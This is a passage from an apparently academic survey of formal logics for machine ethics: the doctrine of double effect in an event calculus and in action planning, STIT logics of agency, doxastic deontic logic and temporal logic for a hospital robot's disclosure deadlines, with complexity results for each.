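This calculus defines its operators by inference rules alone, without possible worlds. One rule derives φ from K(a, t, φ), because whatever an agent knows is true. Under another, an agent intends to fulfil an obligation if it believes it is in situation σ, believes it has the obligation in σ, and does have it. These idealised agents also know everything that follows from what they know, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider them closer to organisations and strategic actors than to ordinary people.

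Let Γ be the background axioms, a the agent, α the action, t the time and H a time horizon. A utility function μ gives each fluent a number at each moment. "Γ ⊢" means that Γ proves the formula that follows, and "Γ ⊬" that it doesn't. The formal clauses are:

- Status: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).
- Balance: Γ proves that the total utility of the fluents the action starts, minus that of the fluents it ends, summed over every moment up to H, exceeds a threshold γ.
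- Intention: for some good effect f, Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)), and for every bad effect f, Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)), where y is a moment after t and no later than H. Ending a bad fluent counts as a good effect, and ending a good one as a bad effect.
- Means: for every bad f at t₁ and good g at t₂, Γ ⊢ ¬(Holds(f, t₁) ▷ Holds(g, t₂)), where ▷ reads "is a means to".

The printed status clause has an extra negation before O. This is apparently a misprint, since with it an action would pass only if Γ could *not* prove that the agent was free to do it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not formalize the regret clause, which requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were otherwise. They leave that reasoning for future work.

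They define ▷ by a deletion test:

1. Confirm that Γ proves f at t₁ and g at a later time t₂.
2. List the individuals that f mentions.
3. Remove every formula in Γ that mentions any of them.
4. If the remaining formulas prove that g does not hold at t₂, then f was a means to g.

(The formula in the paper subtracts the set of formulas that it should keep, but the prose describes the test above.) The paper's example is a stone thrown at a window. Without the stone, the window stays intact. This works because, in the event calculus, nothing changes unless an event changes it, so removing premises can make new conclusions provable.

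### ShadowProver

Applying ordinary first-order reasoning inside a modal operator can lead from true statements to a contradiction. Suppose agent a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer, and Moe owns the knife. If the knowledge operator K were an ordinary predicate, a first-order prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" inside it and conclude that a knows Moe is the killer, contradicting the assumption that a doesn't know this.

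One way to avoid this is to describe the entire proof system in first-order logic and have a first-order prover simulate it. This is accurate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "excruciatingly slow". Their program, ShadowProver, alternates between two steps instead:

1. Replace each modal formula with a propositional atom, its "shadow", and pass the result to a first-order prover.
2. Apply the calculus's modal rules to the original formulas, add whatever they yield, and go back to step 1.

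In the murder case, the first-order prover receives p, ¬q and "Moe = the owner of the knife". The atom p has no parts, so the prover cannot substitute Moe's name into it. The modal rule for knowledge then adds an ordinary first-order formula, "the owner of the knife is the killer". On the next round, the prover can substitute Moe's name into this formula and derive that Moe is the killer, but it never derives that a knows this.

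In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) argue that provers for ethical logics must meet different requirements from provers for, say, temporal logics, and they sketch an algorithm for a fragment of the calculus. By then researchers had also used the calculus to model virtue ethics and *akrasia*, acting against one's own moral judgement.

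### Two trolley cases in the calculus

A runaway trolley is heading for two people on track 1. In the switch case, the agent can divert it to track 2, where it will kill one person, P₃. In the footbridge case, the agent can push P₃ in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him. In 2007, psychologists led by Marc Hauser put 19 such dilemmas, including these two, to a large number of people, whose answers fitted the doctrine regardless of their backgrounds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate both the switch and footbridge cases.

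Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assign each death a utility of −1 and everything else 0, and set the threshold γ at 0.5. The background axioms include the obligation to save the two people on track 1, from which the calculus derives the intention to save them. They would have preferred to derive the obligation too, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects explicitly to save the two people.

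Nothing in Γ forbids either action, and nothing proves that the agent intends P₃'s death. Both actions result in one death instead of two, a gain of 1, which is above the threshold. (This requires a comparison with a run in which the agent does nothing, because the balance formula, read literally, covers only fluents that the action starts or ends and so leaves out the deaths it prevents.)

The cases differ only in the means clause. When the program removes every formula that mentions P₃ from the switch case, the trolley still turns onto track 2 and the pair survive, so P₃'s death is a side effect. When it does the same in the footbridge case, there is nobody to push and the trolley kills the pair. P₃'s death therefore counts as a means, and the push fails the clause.

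| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating inaction | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking the means clause | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

The status and intention clauses took another 0.57 seconds for both cases combined, bringing the total to about 4.2 seconds. This is fast enough for a design tool, but each case has fewer than 40 formulas and only a few individuals, so these times are weak evidence of how long the checks would take in a hospital ward.

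Even this calculus cannot express everything its designers would like. Compliance with the doctrine depends on what can be proved from Γ, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it outside the calculus. The system can check whether an action complies, but it cannot yet represent one agent knowing that another agent's action does. It also cannot state that an agent would comply in every possible situation, because that requires quantifying over formulas. It cannot represent uncertainty either.

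### Permission when the prover doesn't answer

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that provability in first-order logic is undecidable and expect this to cause efficiency problems eventually. They suggest building a library of common proof patterns and are cautiously optimistic because people who verify software or formalise physics routinely overcome the same difficulty.

Two of their clauses make the difficulty worse, though. The status clause requires that there be no proof of a prohibition, and part of the intention clause requires the same for a bad intention. Because provability is only semi-decidable, the prover may never confirm that no proof exists. If a robot treats a timeout as "no proof", it may permit an action merely because the prover was slow to find the prohibition. LogiKEy's partial remedy, a model finder, isn't directly available here because the calculus rejects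 possible-worlds models for its operators.

Bringsjord had defended the use of computationally demanding logics a decade earlier. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that robots should perform only actions that they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could withhold an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that neither robot does these things. Bringsjord and colleagues write down four candidate ethical codes and find that a prover can derive this outcome only from the code that forbids both acts.

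They accept that reasoning in expressive logics is slow, but they offer three reasons for optimism. First, the code, the background axioms and the facts about the hospital would total no more than about four million formulas, and programs could already reason over sets that large fast enough. Second, first-order provers are steadily improving, and their method can use these provers because it translates deontic logics into first-order logic. Third, if the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its actions while human overseers resolve the question with an interactive proof system.

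The paper never mentions undecidability as an obstacle, and the logic in its hospital example is decidable. But it anticipates harder cases, such as Asimov's first law, which forbids robots to harm people and would need quantifiers over states of affairs as well as over people and robots. Do the replies still work for such cases?

The argument from size doesn't hold, because even a small set of axioms can be undecidable. Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of the natural numbers, has only seven axioms, yet no algorithm can decide in every case whether a statement follows from them, however fast the prover is.

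Human oversight is a better reply, partly because the 2006 rule requires a robot to have a proof that an action is permitted, so an unfinished search stops it from acting. The 2017 status clause instead permits an action unless there is a proof against it. A cautious designer could still require a proof of permission when using the later calculus, but stopping can also cause harm. In the trolley cases, two people die if the agent waits for advice, and the doctrine matters most in emergencies like these.

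### Double effect for plans

HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", evaluates actions against small causal models and so avoids open-ended proof search. The version that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe implements utilitarianism, double effect, a do-no-harm principle and a Pareto principle. It runs on a prototype robot named IMMANUEL. According to the abstracts in *Felix Lindner Publications*, the robot can explain its ethical decisions to people.

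Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and judging each action separately can be misleading. A step that lowers utility for a while may be the only route to a much better result. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore extend this kind of ethical judgement from single actions to whole plans. They describe a situation as a planning task, which consists of:

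- variables with finitely many values each, such as a lever that is left or right (a fact is a variable with a value, and a state gives every variable a value);
- actions, each with preconditions and effects, where an effect may depend on the current state;
- external events that happen at fixed times, such as the trolley moving forward;
- an initial state and a goal, which is a list of facts.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where all the goal facts hold. A utility function assigns a number to every action and every fact, and a state's utility is the sum of the utilities of its facts.

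In their switch case, a trolley threatens five people. One variable records whether the five are alive, with a utility of 5 if they are and −5 if they are not. Another records whether one man is alive, with a utility of 1 or −1. If the agent does nothing, the trolley stays on the right-hand track and kills the five, so the final utility is 1 − 5 = −4. If the agent pulls the lever, the trolley moves left and kills the man, so the final utility is 5 − 1 = 4. Pulling the lever is neutral in itself, and the goal is that the five are alive.

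In the footbridge case, the man is either on the bridge or dead on the track. The push moves him from the first state to the second and has a utility of −1 because Lindner and colleagues assume that pushing someone is bad in itself. The advancing trolley kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The final utilities are again −4 and 4.

This version also defines a means by deletion, but it deletes effects, whereas the calculus deletes individuals. A fact m is a means to a goal fact e if e holds at the end of the plan, but deleting m from the effects of some set of the plan's actions makes the plan end without e. When the program replays the altered plan, it skips any action whose preconditions no longer hold. Deleting the man's death from the switch plan still leaves the five alive, but deleting "dead on the track" from the effects of the push leaves the man on the bridge, so the trolley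 kills the five.

To test whether an effect was a means, the program has to try deleting it from every combination of actions, because deleting one occurrence or all of them can miss the dependence. Suppose a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle in order to make an object visible. If the illumination is deleted from only one action, the object stays visible because the other action still lights the room. Deleting it from both shows that illumination was a means. But if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp as the plan would have left it, while removing one does not.

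A plan satisfies the doctrine of double effect if none of its actions has negative utility, at least one goal fact is good, no goal fact is bad, no bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal fact, and the final state has positive utility. Pulling the lever satisfies all five conditions. Pushing the man violates two of them, because pushing is bad in itself and his death is a means to the goal.

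Lindner and colleagues define five other principles in the same language and prove how much computation it takes to check a given plan against each.

| Principle | When a plan is permissible | Switch | Push | Checking a given plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | Skipping some of its actions would not have avoided any harm in the final state | No | No | co-NP-complete |
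| No instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to a goal fact | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The five conditions above hold | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | No reachable state has higher utility | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | No alternative plan would have avoided any harm in the final state | No | No | PSPACE-complete |

The do-no-harm principle permits inaction in both trolley cases, since an agent that does nothing has no action it could skip to prevent the five deaths. The Asimovian principle forbids both action and inaction, so the agent has no permissible option.

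### What checking a plan costs

To check a plan against the deontological principle, a program only has to read through the plan and look for an action with negative utility. For do-no-harm, it may have to search every subset of the plan's actions for one whose removal prevents a harm, and each extra action doubles the number of subsets. The problem is in co-NP because a violation is easy to verify. Given the harm and the actions to skip, a program can replay the shortened plan and check whether the harm still occurs.

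To show that no fundamentally easier method exists (unless P = NP), Lindner and colleagues use a reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three atoms or negated atoms with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Take the formula

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

and suppose that x, y and z start out false, that an alarm is off, and that the alarm being off is the only harm. The corresponding plan has seven actions:

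1. X, Y and Z make x, y and z true, respectively.
2. C₁ and C₂ each test one clause and set a marker if it is true.
3. G achieves the goal, and also turns the alarm on if both markers are set.
4. B turns the alarm off.

The full plan ends with the alarm off. It can end with the alarm on only if the agent skips B and the actions it keeps from X, Y and Z make both clauses true. Skipping Y, Z and B works, because x is then true while y and z are false. The plan is therefore impermissible, and in general such a plan is impermissible exactly when its formula is satisfiable. Deciding impermissibility is thus NP-hard, and deciding permissibility is co-NP-hard.

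The 2019 proof seems to contain two slips. Its version of G sets the alarm variable to the harmful value, and its last line gives impermissibility as co-NP-hard. Correcting both gives the argument above and leaves the theorem unchanged. The journal version is *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans* (2020).

The means clause leads to the same complexity because the program has to consider subsets of effects instead of subsets of actions. The program can check the rest of the double-effect principle in polynomial time, so only the means clause makes the problem hard.

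The utilitarian principle is harder because it compares the plan with everything else the agent could have done. Any planning task can be extended with two independent rewards of 1 each, with everything else worth 0. The agent can collect the first reward at any time, but can collect the second only after achieving the task's original goal. A plan that collects just the first reward is optimal exactly when the original goal is unreachable. Checking optimality is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, which is PSPACE-complete. The Asimovian principle has the same complexity for a similar reason. If the only harm is failing to reach some goal, doing nothing is wrong exactly when a plan could reach that goal.

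Double effect avoids this search because it requires only positive utility, but this makes it too permissive in some cases. Suppose the trolley has a brake that would save all six people. A plan to pull the lever and kill the man would still satisfy all five conditions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord interpret the regret clause as requiring that the action be unavoidable, which should rule this plan out, but neither encoding includes the clause. Adding it to the planning version would mean checking whether some harmless plan could reach the goal, which is itself a planning problem. The full doctrine would therefore probably be about as hard to check as utilitarianism in this language.

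These are worst-case results, and a short plan is easy to check under any of the principles. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) considers why such complexity should matter to philosophers and machine ethicists.

### What the planning version drops and gains

Both encodings give the same verdicts on the switch and the footbridge, so these cases cannot show that the doctrine needs a first-order modal logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that it does, and describe propositional models as "insufficiently expressive". To support that claim, they need situations that differ in ways the planning language cannot represent.

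The planning version loses less of the calculus's treatment of intention than one might expect. In the planning version, an agent intends whatever is on its list of goals. That is enough to distinguish the two cars, because only one has "the dog is dead" as a goal. For a robot controlled by a planner, the list is also a reasonable account of what it intends, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves say. But the planning version can't derive an intention from beliefs and obligations, or distinguish what an agent intends from what someone else thinks it intends.

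The loss of nested beliefs is more serious. A modeller could add a variable for "Ana is misled", but would have to specify by hand every action that makes it true, because nothing in the language connects the variable to what the robot knows or what Ana believes. Part (d) of the disclosure norm therefore becomes a list of special cases. Obligations also lose their conditions, because each action has one fixed utility. If disclosure is acceptable with consent and wrong without it, the modeller needs two separate actions.

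The planning language also has no quantifiers, so a model covers only the people and things the modeller listed in advance, as a grounded rule does. The calculus can state a rule about everyone, although its reported simulations used only named people.

The calculus also differs from the planning version in that it tests harms at every moment up to the horizon, not only those that persist to the end. If a robot frightens Ana into taking her medicine and calms her down afterwards, her fear was a means, but the planning version ignores it because it is absent from the final state. Lindner and colleagues remedy this by adding a permanent fact to record that the harm occurred.

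The two deletion tests also fail in different cases. The calculus removes every formula about an individual, so its test can go wrong when the harm and the benefit involve the same individual, a weakness that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge. For example, a painkiller might relieve Ana's pain but slow her breathing. Removing every formula about Ana also removes the relief, so the test would count the slowed breathing as a means to the relief. The planning test avoids this error because it deletes only the slowed breathing, which leaves the relief in place.

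In the footbridge case, the result of the planning version's no-instrumental-harm test depends on how the modeller chooses variables. "Dead on the track" combines the man's death with the position of his body, and only his body stops the trolley. If the modeller gives each its own variable, deleting the death leaves the body on the track and the five alive, so his death is no longer a means and the push passes the test. Double effect would still forbid the push, but only because the modeller gave pushing a negative utility. The calculus reaches the usual verdict either way, since it removes the man altogether. Both weaknesses come from how the researchers defined "means", not from the expressiveness of the logic, and a different definition might fix either one.

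In return for these losses, the planning version always gives an answer. It has only finitely many subsets to try, so it can establish that a harm is not a means, whereas a search for proofs may never settle this. The program can also report which conditions a plan violates.

It also handles combinations of actions better. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had sketched a test for ordinary planners, in which one effect is a means to another if some action requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions may serve different parts of the goal. For example, a robot might wake a patient to give her a pill, and then turn off the corridor lights. Under the test, waking her counts as a means to darkening the corridor simply because the robot gives her the pill first. The test also misses cases like the lamp and the candle, where only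 several actions together explain the result.

### Uncertain outcomes and several theories

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that Lindner and colleagues' planning approach assumes determinism, meaning that every action has a known result. The results of a real robot's actions are rarely certain, and its designers may not agree on one moral theory. The paper proposes a planning framework that handles probabilities and several moral theories at once. People affected by the system can rank the theories, and theories may share a rank.

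The program compares policies using a procedure adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, which is to imagine each possible outcome and ask whether the decision would look justified in hindsight, given what the agent knew when it decided. An outcome counts against a policy if it violates a moral theory and the agent could foresee that another policy would have done better by that theory. The program adds up the probabilities of these outcomes for each policy and prefers the policy with the lowest total.

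In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, or 84% overall. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting −8.4, so a utilitarian would steal.

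Kolker and colleagues also include a duty not to steal. Every outcome of stealing violates that duty, so stealing has a total of 1. Waiting is open to criticism only in the outcomes where Hal dies, so its total is 0.84. Waiting is the better of the two policies because its total is lower. Unlike the Asimovian principle, the procedure always yields a recommendation, even when every option is open to criticism.

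It is less clear how the doctrine of double effect would fit into this framework. Each theory evaluates individual transitions between states, and the program combines those evaluations over time. The means clause depends on how the whole plan would have ended without some of its effects, and no single transition contains that information.

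## Logics of agency and belief

Part (d) of the disclosure norm forbids the robot to knowingly bring about a false belief in Ana. The event calculus with belief operators can represent what the robot knows, what Ana believes and which actions each performs, but it has no operator for bringing something about. STIT, short for "seeing to it that", is a family of logics built around such an operator. Nuel Belnap and other philosophers have developed it since the 1980s, and John Horty extended it to obligations in a 2001 book.

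### Moments, histories and choices

A STIT model is a tree of moments, each with one past and possibly many futures. A history is a complete branch of the tree, one full course of events. At each moment an agent has a set of choices, and each choice is itself a set of histories, the ones that remain possible once the agent has made it. Histories that share a moment can diverge afterwards, so a formula is true or false at a moment on a particular history. Three operators do most of the work:

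- □p, "p is settled": p holds on every history through the moment.
- [i]p, "agent i sees to it that p": p holds on every history in the choice that i makes. Logicians call this operator Chellas's STIT, after Brian Chellas.
- [i dstit: p], the deliberative version: [i]p holds and p is not settled, so p could have turned out false.

Suppose the robot can print Ana's record on the corridor printer or hold it back, while Ben can look at the printer or walk past. This gives four histories:

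| | Ben looks | Ben walks past |
|---|---|---|
| Robot prints | Ben reads the record | Ben reads nothing |
| Robot holds back | Ben reads nothing | Ben reads nothing |

Let p be "Ben reads the record", and take the history where the robot prints and Ben looks. In that history p is true but [robot]p is false, because the robot's choice also contains the history where Ben walks past. [Ben]p is false too, because Ben's choice also contains the history where he looks and finds an empty tray. A group's choice contains the histories that all its members' choices have in common. The robot's and Ben's choices have only one history in common, so together they see to it that Ben reads the record, though neither could have ensured this alone.

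The difference affects how a hospital should word its rule. "The robot must not see to it that Ben reads the record" allows the robot to print the record, because printing it does not guarantee that Ben will read it. "The robot must see to it that Ben does not read the record" forbids printing, because the robot can guarantee that Ben does not read the record only by not printing it. Standard deontic logic can express both rules only as O¬p.

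Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, make a similar case for self-driving cars. A car that *will* change lanes may not make the change itself, since a slippery patch may cause it. A car may also fail to change lanes when it *can* or *ought* to. STIT writes "can" as ◇[car]p, meaning that the car sees to it that p on some history through this moment.

### Obligations over choices

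Horty derives obligations from a number attached to each history, its value. The definition has four steps:

1. A set of histories Y is at least as good as a set Z if every history in Y is worth at least as much as every history in Z.
2. One choice is at least as good as another if this holds for every combination of choices that the other agents could make.
3. A choice is optimal if no other choice is strictly better, where "strictly better" means at least as good and not the other way round.
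4. The agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal choice guarantees p. (This simple form assumes that the agent has finitely many choices.)

In the printer example, let the history where Ben reads the record be worth −1 and the others 0. Holding back is better if Ben looks and equally good if he doesn't, so it is the robot's only optimal choice. The robot therefore ought to see to it that Ben does not read the record.

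Groups can have obligations that their members lack. Suppose the robot and a nurse can each tell Ana about a leak. The outcome is worth 1 if exactly one of them tells her, and 0 if neither does or if both do and their accounts conflict. Telling her is the robot's better choice only if the nurse stays silent. Both of the robot's choices are therefore optimal, so it has no obligation to tell her, and neither does the nurse. But if we apply the definition to their joint choices, the pair ought to see to it that exactly one of them tells Ana. If neither does, the pair has violated its obligation although neither member has violated one, so a program that checks each agent separately will report no violation.

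### How many agents it takes to lose decidability

The complexity of STIT depends on the number of agents and on whether formulas can mention groups. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) proves that, for individual agents and without temporal operators, satisfiability is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more, with either Chellas's operator or the deliberative one. NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, in that every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in exponential time. A satisfiable formula of n symbols has a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, so the search for a model is finite.

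Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved that adding operators for groups makes the problem undecidable when there are three or more agents, even without temporal operators. They also proved that no finite list of axiom schemas, with the usual inference rules, generates all the valid formulas.

The undecidability arises because group operators can act like first-order quantifiers. If there are three agents and their choices together determine everything, each history is a point in a cube whose three coordinates are those choices. The operator for agents 2 and 3 as a group keeps their coordinates fixed and varies agent 1's, so it works like the quantifier "for every x₁". The operators for the other two pairs work like "for every x₂" and "for every x₃". Nesting these operators moves the point of evaluation through the cube along one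 axis at a time, much as nesting quantifiers does in first-order logic with three variables, which is already undecidable.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that group STIT is undecidable by translating S5³ into it. S5³ is a modal logic of three-dimensional grids that was already known to be undecidable. The same translation does not work with operators for individuals, because [1] fixes one coordinate and lets the other two vary at once. Nesting a second individual operator inside it lets all three vary, so [1][2]p is equivalent to □p. Individual STIT therefore remains decidable for any number of agents.

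Undecidability does not require complicated formulas. In 2014, Schwarzentruber and Semmling, in *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, studied formulas that nest operators at most two deep, such as "it is possible that this group sees to it that p". Their results depend on where negation may appear:

| Fragment | What negation can express | Satisfiability, fixed number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| dfSTIT | "The robot could not have guaranteed that Ben reads nothing" | NP-complete |
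| dfSTIT2 | "The robot could have left it open whether Ben reads the record" | NP-complete |
| boolSTIT | Both | Undecidable |

The first fragment allows negation of a whole claim about what is possible, and the second allows negation of a "sees to it" statement inside such a claim. Schwarzentruber and Semmling give the condition for boolSTIT as "more than 3 agents", but they may mean three or more, because they describe the 2008 theorem, which covers exactly three, in similar words.

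They also point out that some satisfiable formulas of group STIT have only infinite models, which puts those models out of Nitpick's reach.

There are other ways to keep satisfiability decidable. If the groups mentioned form a chain, such as the robot alone, the robot and a nurse, and the whole staff, satisfiability is NP-complete. Coalition logic merges "it is possible that", "the group sees to it that" and "at the next moment" into a single operator and is PSPACE-complete. It can express what a group is able to do but not what the group actually does, which an inquiry after a leak would need to establish.

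Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, partly because of undecidability in logic. For agency, that conclusion depends on which norms the machine has to handle. None of the four parts of the disclosure norm mentions a group.

### Checking proofs and checking models

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded a natural deduction system for Horty's logic in Athena, a program for writing and checking proofs. They wanted a robot's designers to be able to show by machine-checked proof that an action is permissible or obligatory. An English translation of the proof would then explain why the robot acted as it did.

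A failed search for a proof does not by itself show that no proof exists. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) solves this problem for multi-agent deontic STIT logics with a proof-search algorithm that decides whether a formula is valid. The algorithm always terminates because it detects when the search has begun to loop.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead ask whether a particular system has a given obligation. Their model checker determines this from a finite model of the system with numerical weights on its transitions. It uses Horty's logic with temporal formulas inside, and they tried it on a highway-driving controller from the literature.

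The weights determine the value of each history, so an obligation here is what the car must ensure to maximise its own objective. When no other agents are modelled, one action is at least as good as another only if its worst history is worth at least as much as the other's best. Suppose changing lanes is worth between 3 and 8, and staying is worth between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so both actions are optimal and the car ought to ensure only what both guarantee. If staying were worth between 1 and 2, changing lanes would be obligatory.

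This change of task replaces an open-ended search for a proof with a calculation on one finite model, and it can reveal obligations the designers did not intend. If they had given too much weight to speed, the checker might report that the car ought to tailgate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare designing obligations this way to reward shaping, which means adjusting the rewards a learning system learns from.

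A model checker can't determine whether a rulebook has unacceptable consequences in situations outside the model. To answer a question of that kind, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars, and used the formulas to derive that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident. This result is about the rules themselves, so it doesn't depend on which controller a car uses. The result for the highway controller applies only to that controller, and only insofar as its model matches the real car and road.

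### Knowledge, belief and part (d)

With operators for knowledge and belief added to STIT, the situation that part (d) forbids becomes

K_robot ¬p ∧ [robot dstit: B_ana p]

The deliberative operator is the right one here because, under Chellas's operator, the robot counts as having seen to it that Ana believes p even if she would have believed p whatever anyone did.

But the formula is too narrow to forbid every lie. STIT requires agents' choices to be independent, so no choice by one agent can block a choice by another. If Ana can choose whether to trust the robot, lying to her does not guarantee that she believes the lie. The robot therefore hasn't "seen to it" that she believes it, and the formula does not forbid the lie. To forbid lying, the norm has to be about what the robot tells Ana rather than what she ends up believing.

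A simpler logic can express a rule of that kind. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) starts from a deontic logic much weaker than KD, in which an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. ("Doxastic" means concerning belief.) The paper then requires the content of a norm, whether O or its counterpart F ("forbidden"), to be an atom, such as "the robot tells Ana", or another norm built from atoms in the same way. A conditional norm O(q|φ) makes q obligatory whenever φ is true, and φ may be a compound formula.

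This restriction on content keeps the complexity low. No norm about one atom implies a norm about a different atom, so a program can treat Oq as a new atom. For each conditional norm, the program adds the implication (O(q|φ) ∧ φ) → Oq, then passes the resulting formulas to a propositional solver. Satisfiability is NP-complete and validity is co-NP-complete.

The restriction also removes the odd inference from a duty to "tell Ana" to a duty to "tell Ana or wipe the log", since O can't apply to a disjunction. A duty that allows a choice, such as notifying either the patient or her guardian, must be expressed with a new atom "notified" and a formula defining it.

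These results are for the logic without beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni then add a belief operator for each agent, which may appear in a norm's condition but not in its content. They conjecture that satisfiability for the extended logic is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the multi-agent logic of belief it builds on.

Conditions that refer to an agent's beliefs can distinguish believing something from being unable to rule it out. In one example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind, and there may be a cyclist on the car's right. "Don't move right if you believe a cyclist is there" and "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist" are different formulas, and only the second stops a car that is unsure from moving right.

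The program gives each norm a weight and chooses the action that minimises the total weight of violations in the worst case compatible with the car's beliefs. Suppose failing to make way has weight 1 and moving right when a cyclist is there has weight 2. If the car's beliefs leave open whether there is a cyclist, it should stay put, because the worst case is 1 for staying and 2 for moving right, even though moving right would violate neither norm if the road is in fact clear.

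The two perspectives agree if the norms depend only on the car's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. When the norms depend only on the car's beliefs and every available decision is consistent with the facts and beliefs, finding the best decision given those beliefs translates in polynomial time into weighted MaxSAT, which means satisfying every mandatory constraint while minimizing the total weight of the optional ones violated. MaxSAT is NP-hard, but mature solvers exist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented and tested their translation. Basing norms on beliefs also excuses honest mistakes, so a car that wrongly believes the cyclist is absent breaks no such norm when it moves into her path.

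This logic can express only some of part (d). Let t stand for "the robot tells Ana that p". The norm F(t | B_robot ¬p) forbids the robot to tell Ana that p when it believes p is false, which covers outright lies whether or not she believes them. A true but misleading remark and a silence that leaves her with the wrong impression each need a separate norm.

Defining an atom for "Ana is misled" wouldn't help the robot choose an action, because the decision problem fixes in advance everything except the robot's own decisions and its beliefs about them. Ana's beliefs are therefore fixed, and no available action can mislead or correct her. A designer could instead add a duty to correct Ana whenever the robot believes that p is false and that she believes p. That duty would apply whether the robot had caused her false belief or she had picked it up from Ben.

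## Temporal logic for deadlines and learning agents

Part (c) of the disclosure norm requires the robot to tell Ana about a leak within 24 hours. The event calculus can express this deadline because its formulas refer to times directly, but a search for a proof in it may never end. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is decidable because it has no quantifiers and describes time with a few operators. Engineers have used LTL to verify hardware and software since Amir Pnueli proposed it for programs in 1977, and machine ethics researchers can use their tools.

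### Always, eventually, until

An LTL formula is true or false on a run, which is an infinite sequence of states. Each state settles which atoms are true at that moment. LTL adds four operators to propositional logic:

- Xp, "next": p is true in the next state.
- Fp, "eventually": p is true now or in some later state.
- Gp, "always": p is true now and in every later state.
- p U q, "until": q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that.

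Let *leak* stand for "the robot discloses Ana's record without her consent" and t for "the robot tells Ana". Without its deadline, part (c) is G(leak → Ft). Metric temporal logic puts time limits on the operators, so it can express the whole rule:

G(leak → F≤24 t)

Here F≤24 means "within 24 hours". Suppose the robot's log looks like this, with no events afterwards:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | leak |
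| Monday 18:00 | leak |
| Tuesday 08:00 | robot tells Ana |
| Tuesday 15:00 | leak |
| Wednesday 16:00 | robot tells Ana |

The robot tells Ana 23 hours after the first leak and 14 hours after the second, but 25 hours after the third. The metric formula is therefore false, while the version without a deadline is true. Ordinary LTL can also express the deadline if every state lasts the same fixed time, but the formula then needs 24 nested X's for one-hour states, or 1,440 for one-minute states.

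Tuesday's message counts as a message about both of Monday's leaks, even if the robot mentioned only one, because t is a single atom. To require a message about each leak, the designer needs separate atoms for each, as with grounding.

### Monitoring, satisfiability and synthesis

Monitoring a log against part (c) takes little computation, because the program only has to remember the time of the oldest unreported leak and raise an alarm once 24 hours have passed. For LTL in general, checking a finite log takes time proportional to the length of the log times the length of the formula. The deadline also makes violations detectable, since without one the robot might still tell Ana tomorrow, and no finite log could prove a violation.

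Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that deciding whether any run satisfies a set of LTL rules is PSPACE-complete. LTL model checking, which checks every run of a finite system, is also PSPACE-complete. This makes it harder than the modal model checking in the first section. The time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but formulas are usually short, and the time grows only linearly with the size of the system.

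Deadlines make satisfiability harder to decide. If time passes in whole steps, satisfiability for metric temporal logic is EXPSPACE-complete, where EXPSPACE allows exponential memory and PSPACE only polynomial. The increase arises because "1,440" takes four digits to write but stands for 1,440 nested X's. If time is continuous and formulas can require an event *exactly* 24 hours later, satisfiability is undecidable. Part (c) sets a period rather than an instant, so it fits in the fragment that allows only periods, which is decidable.

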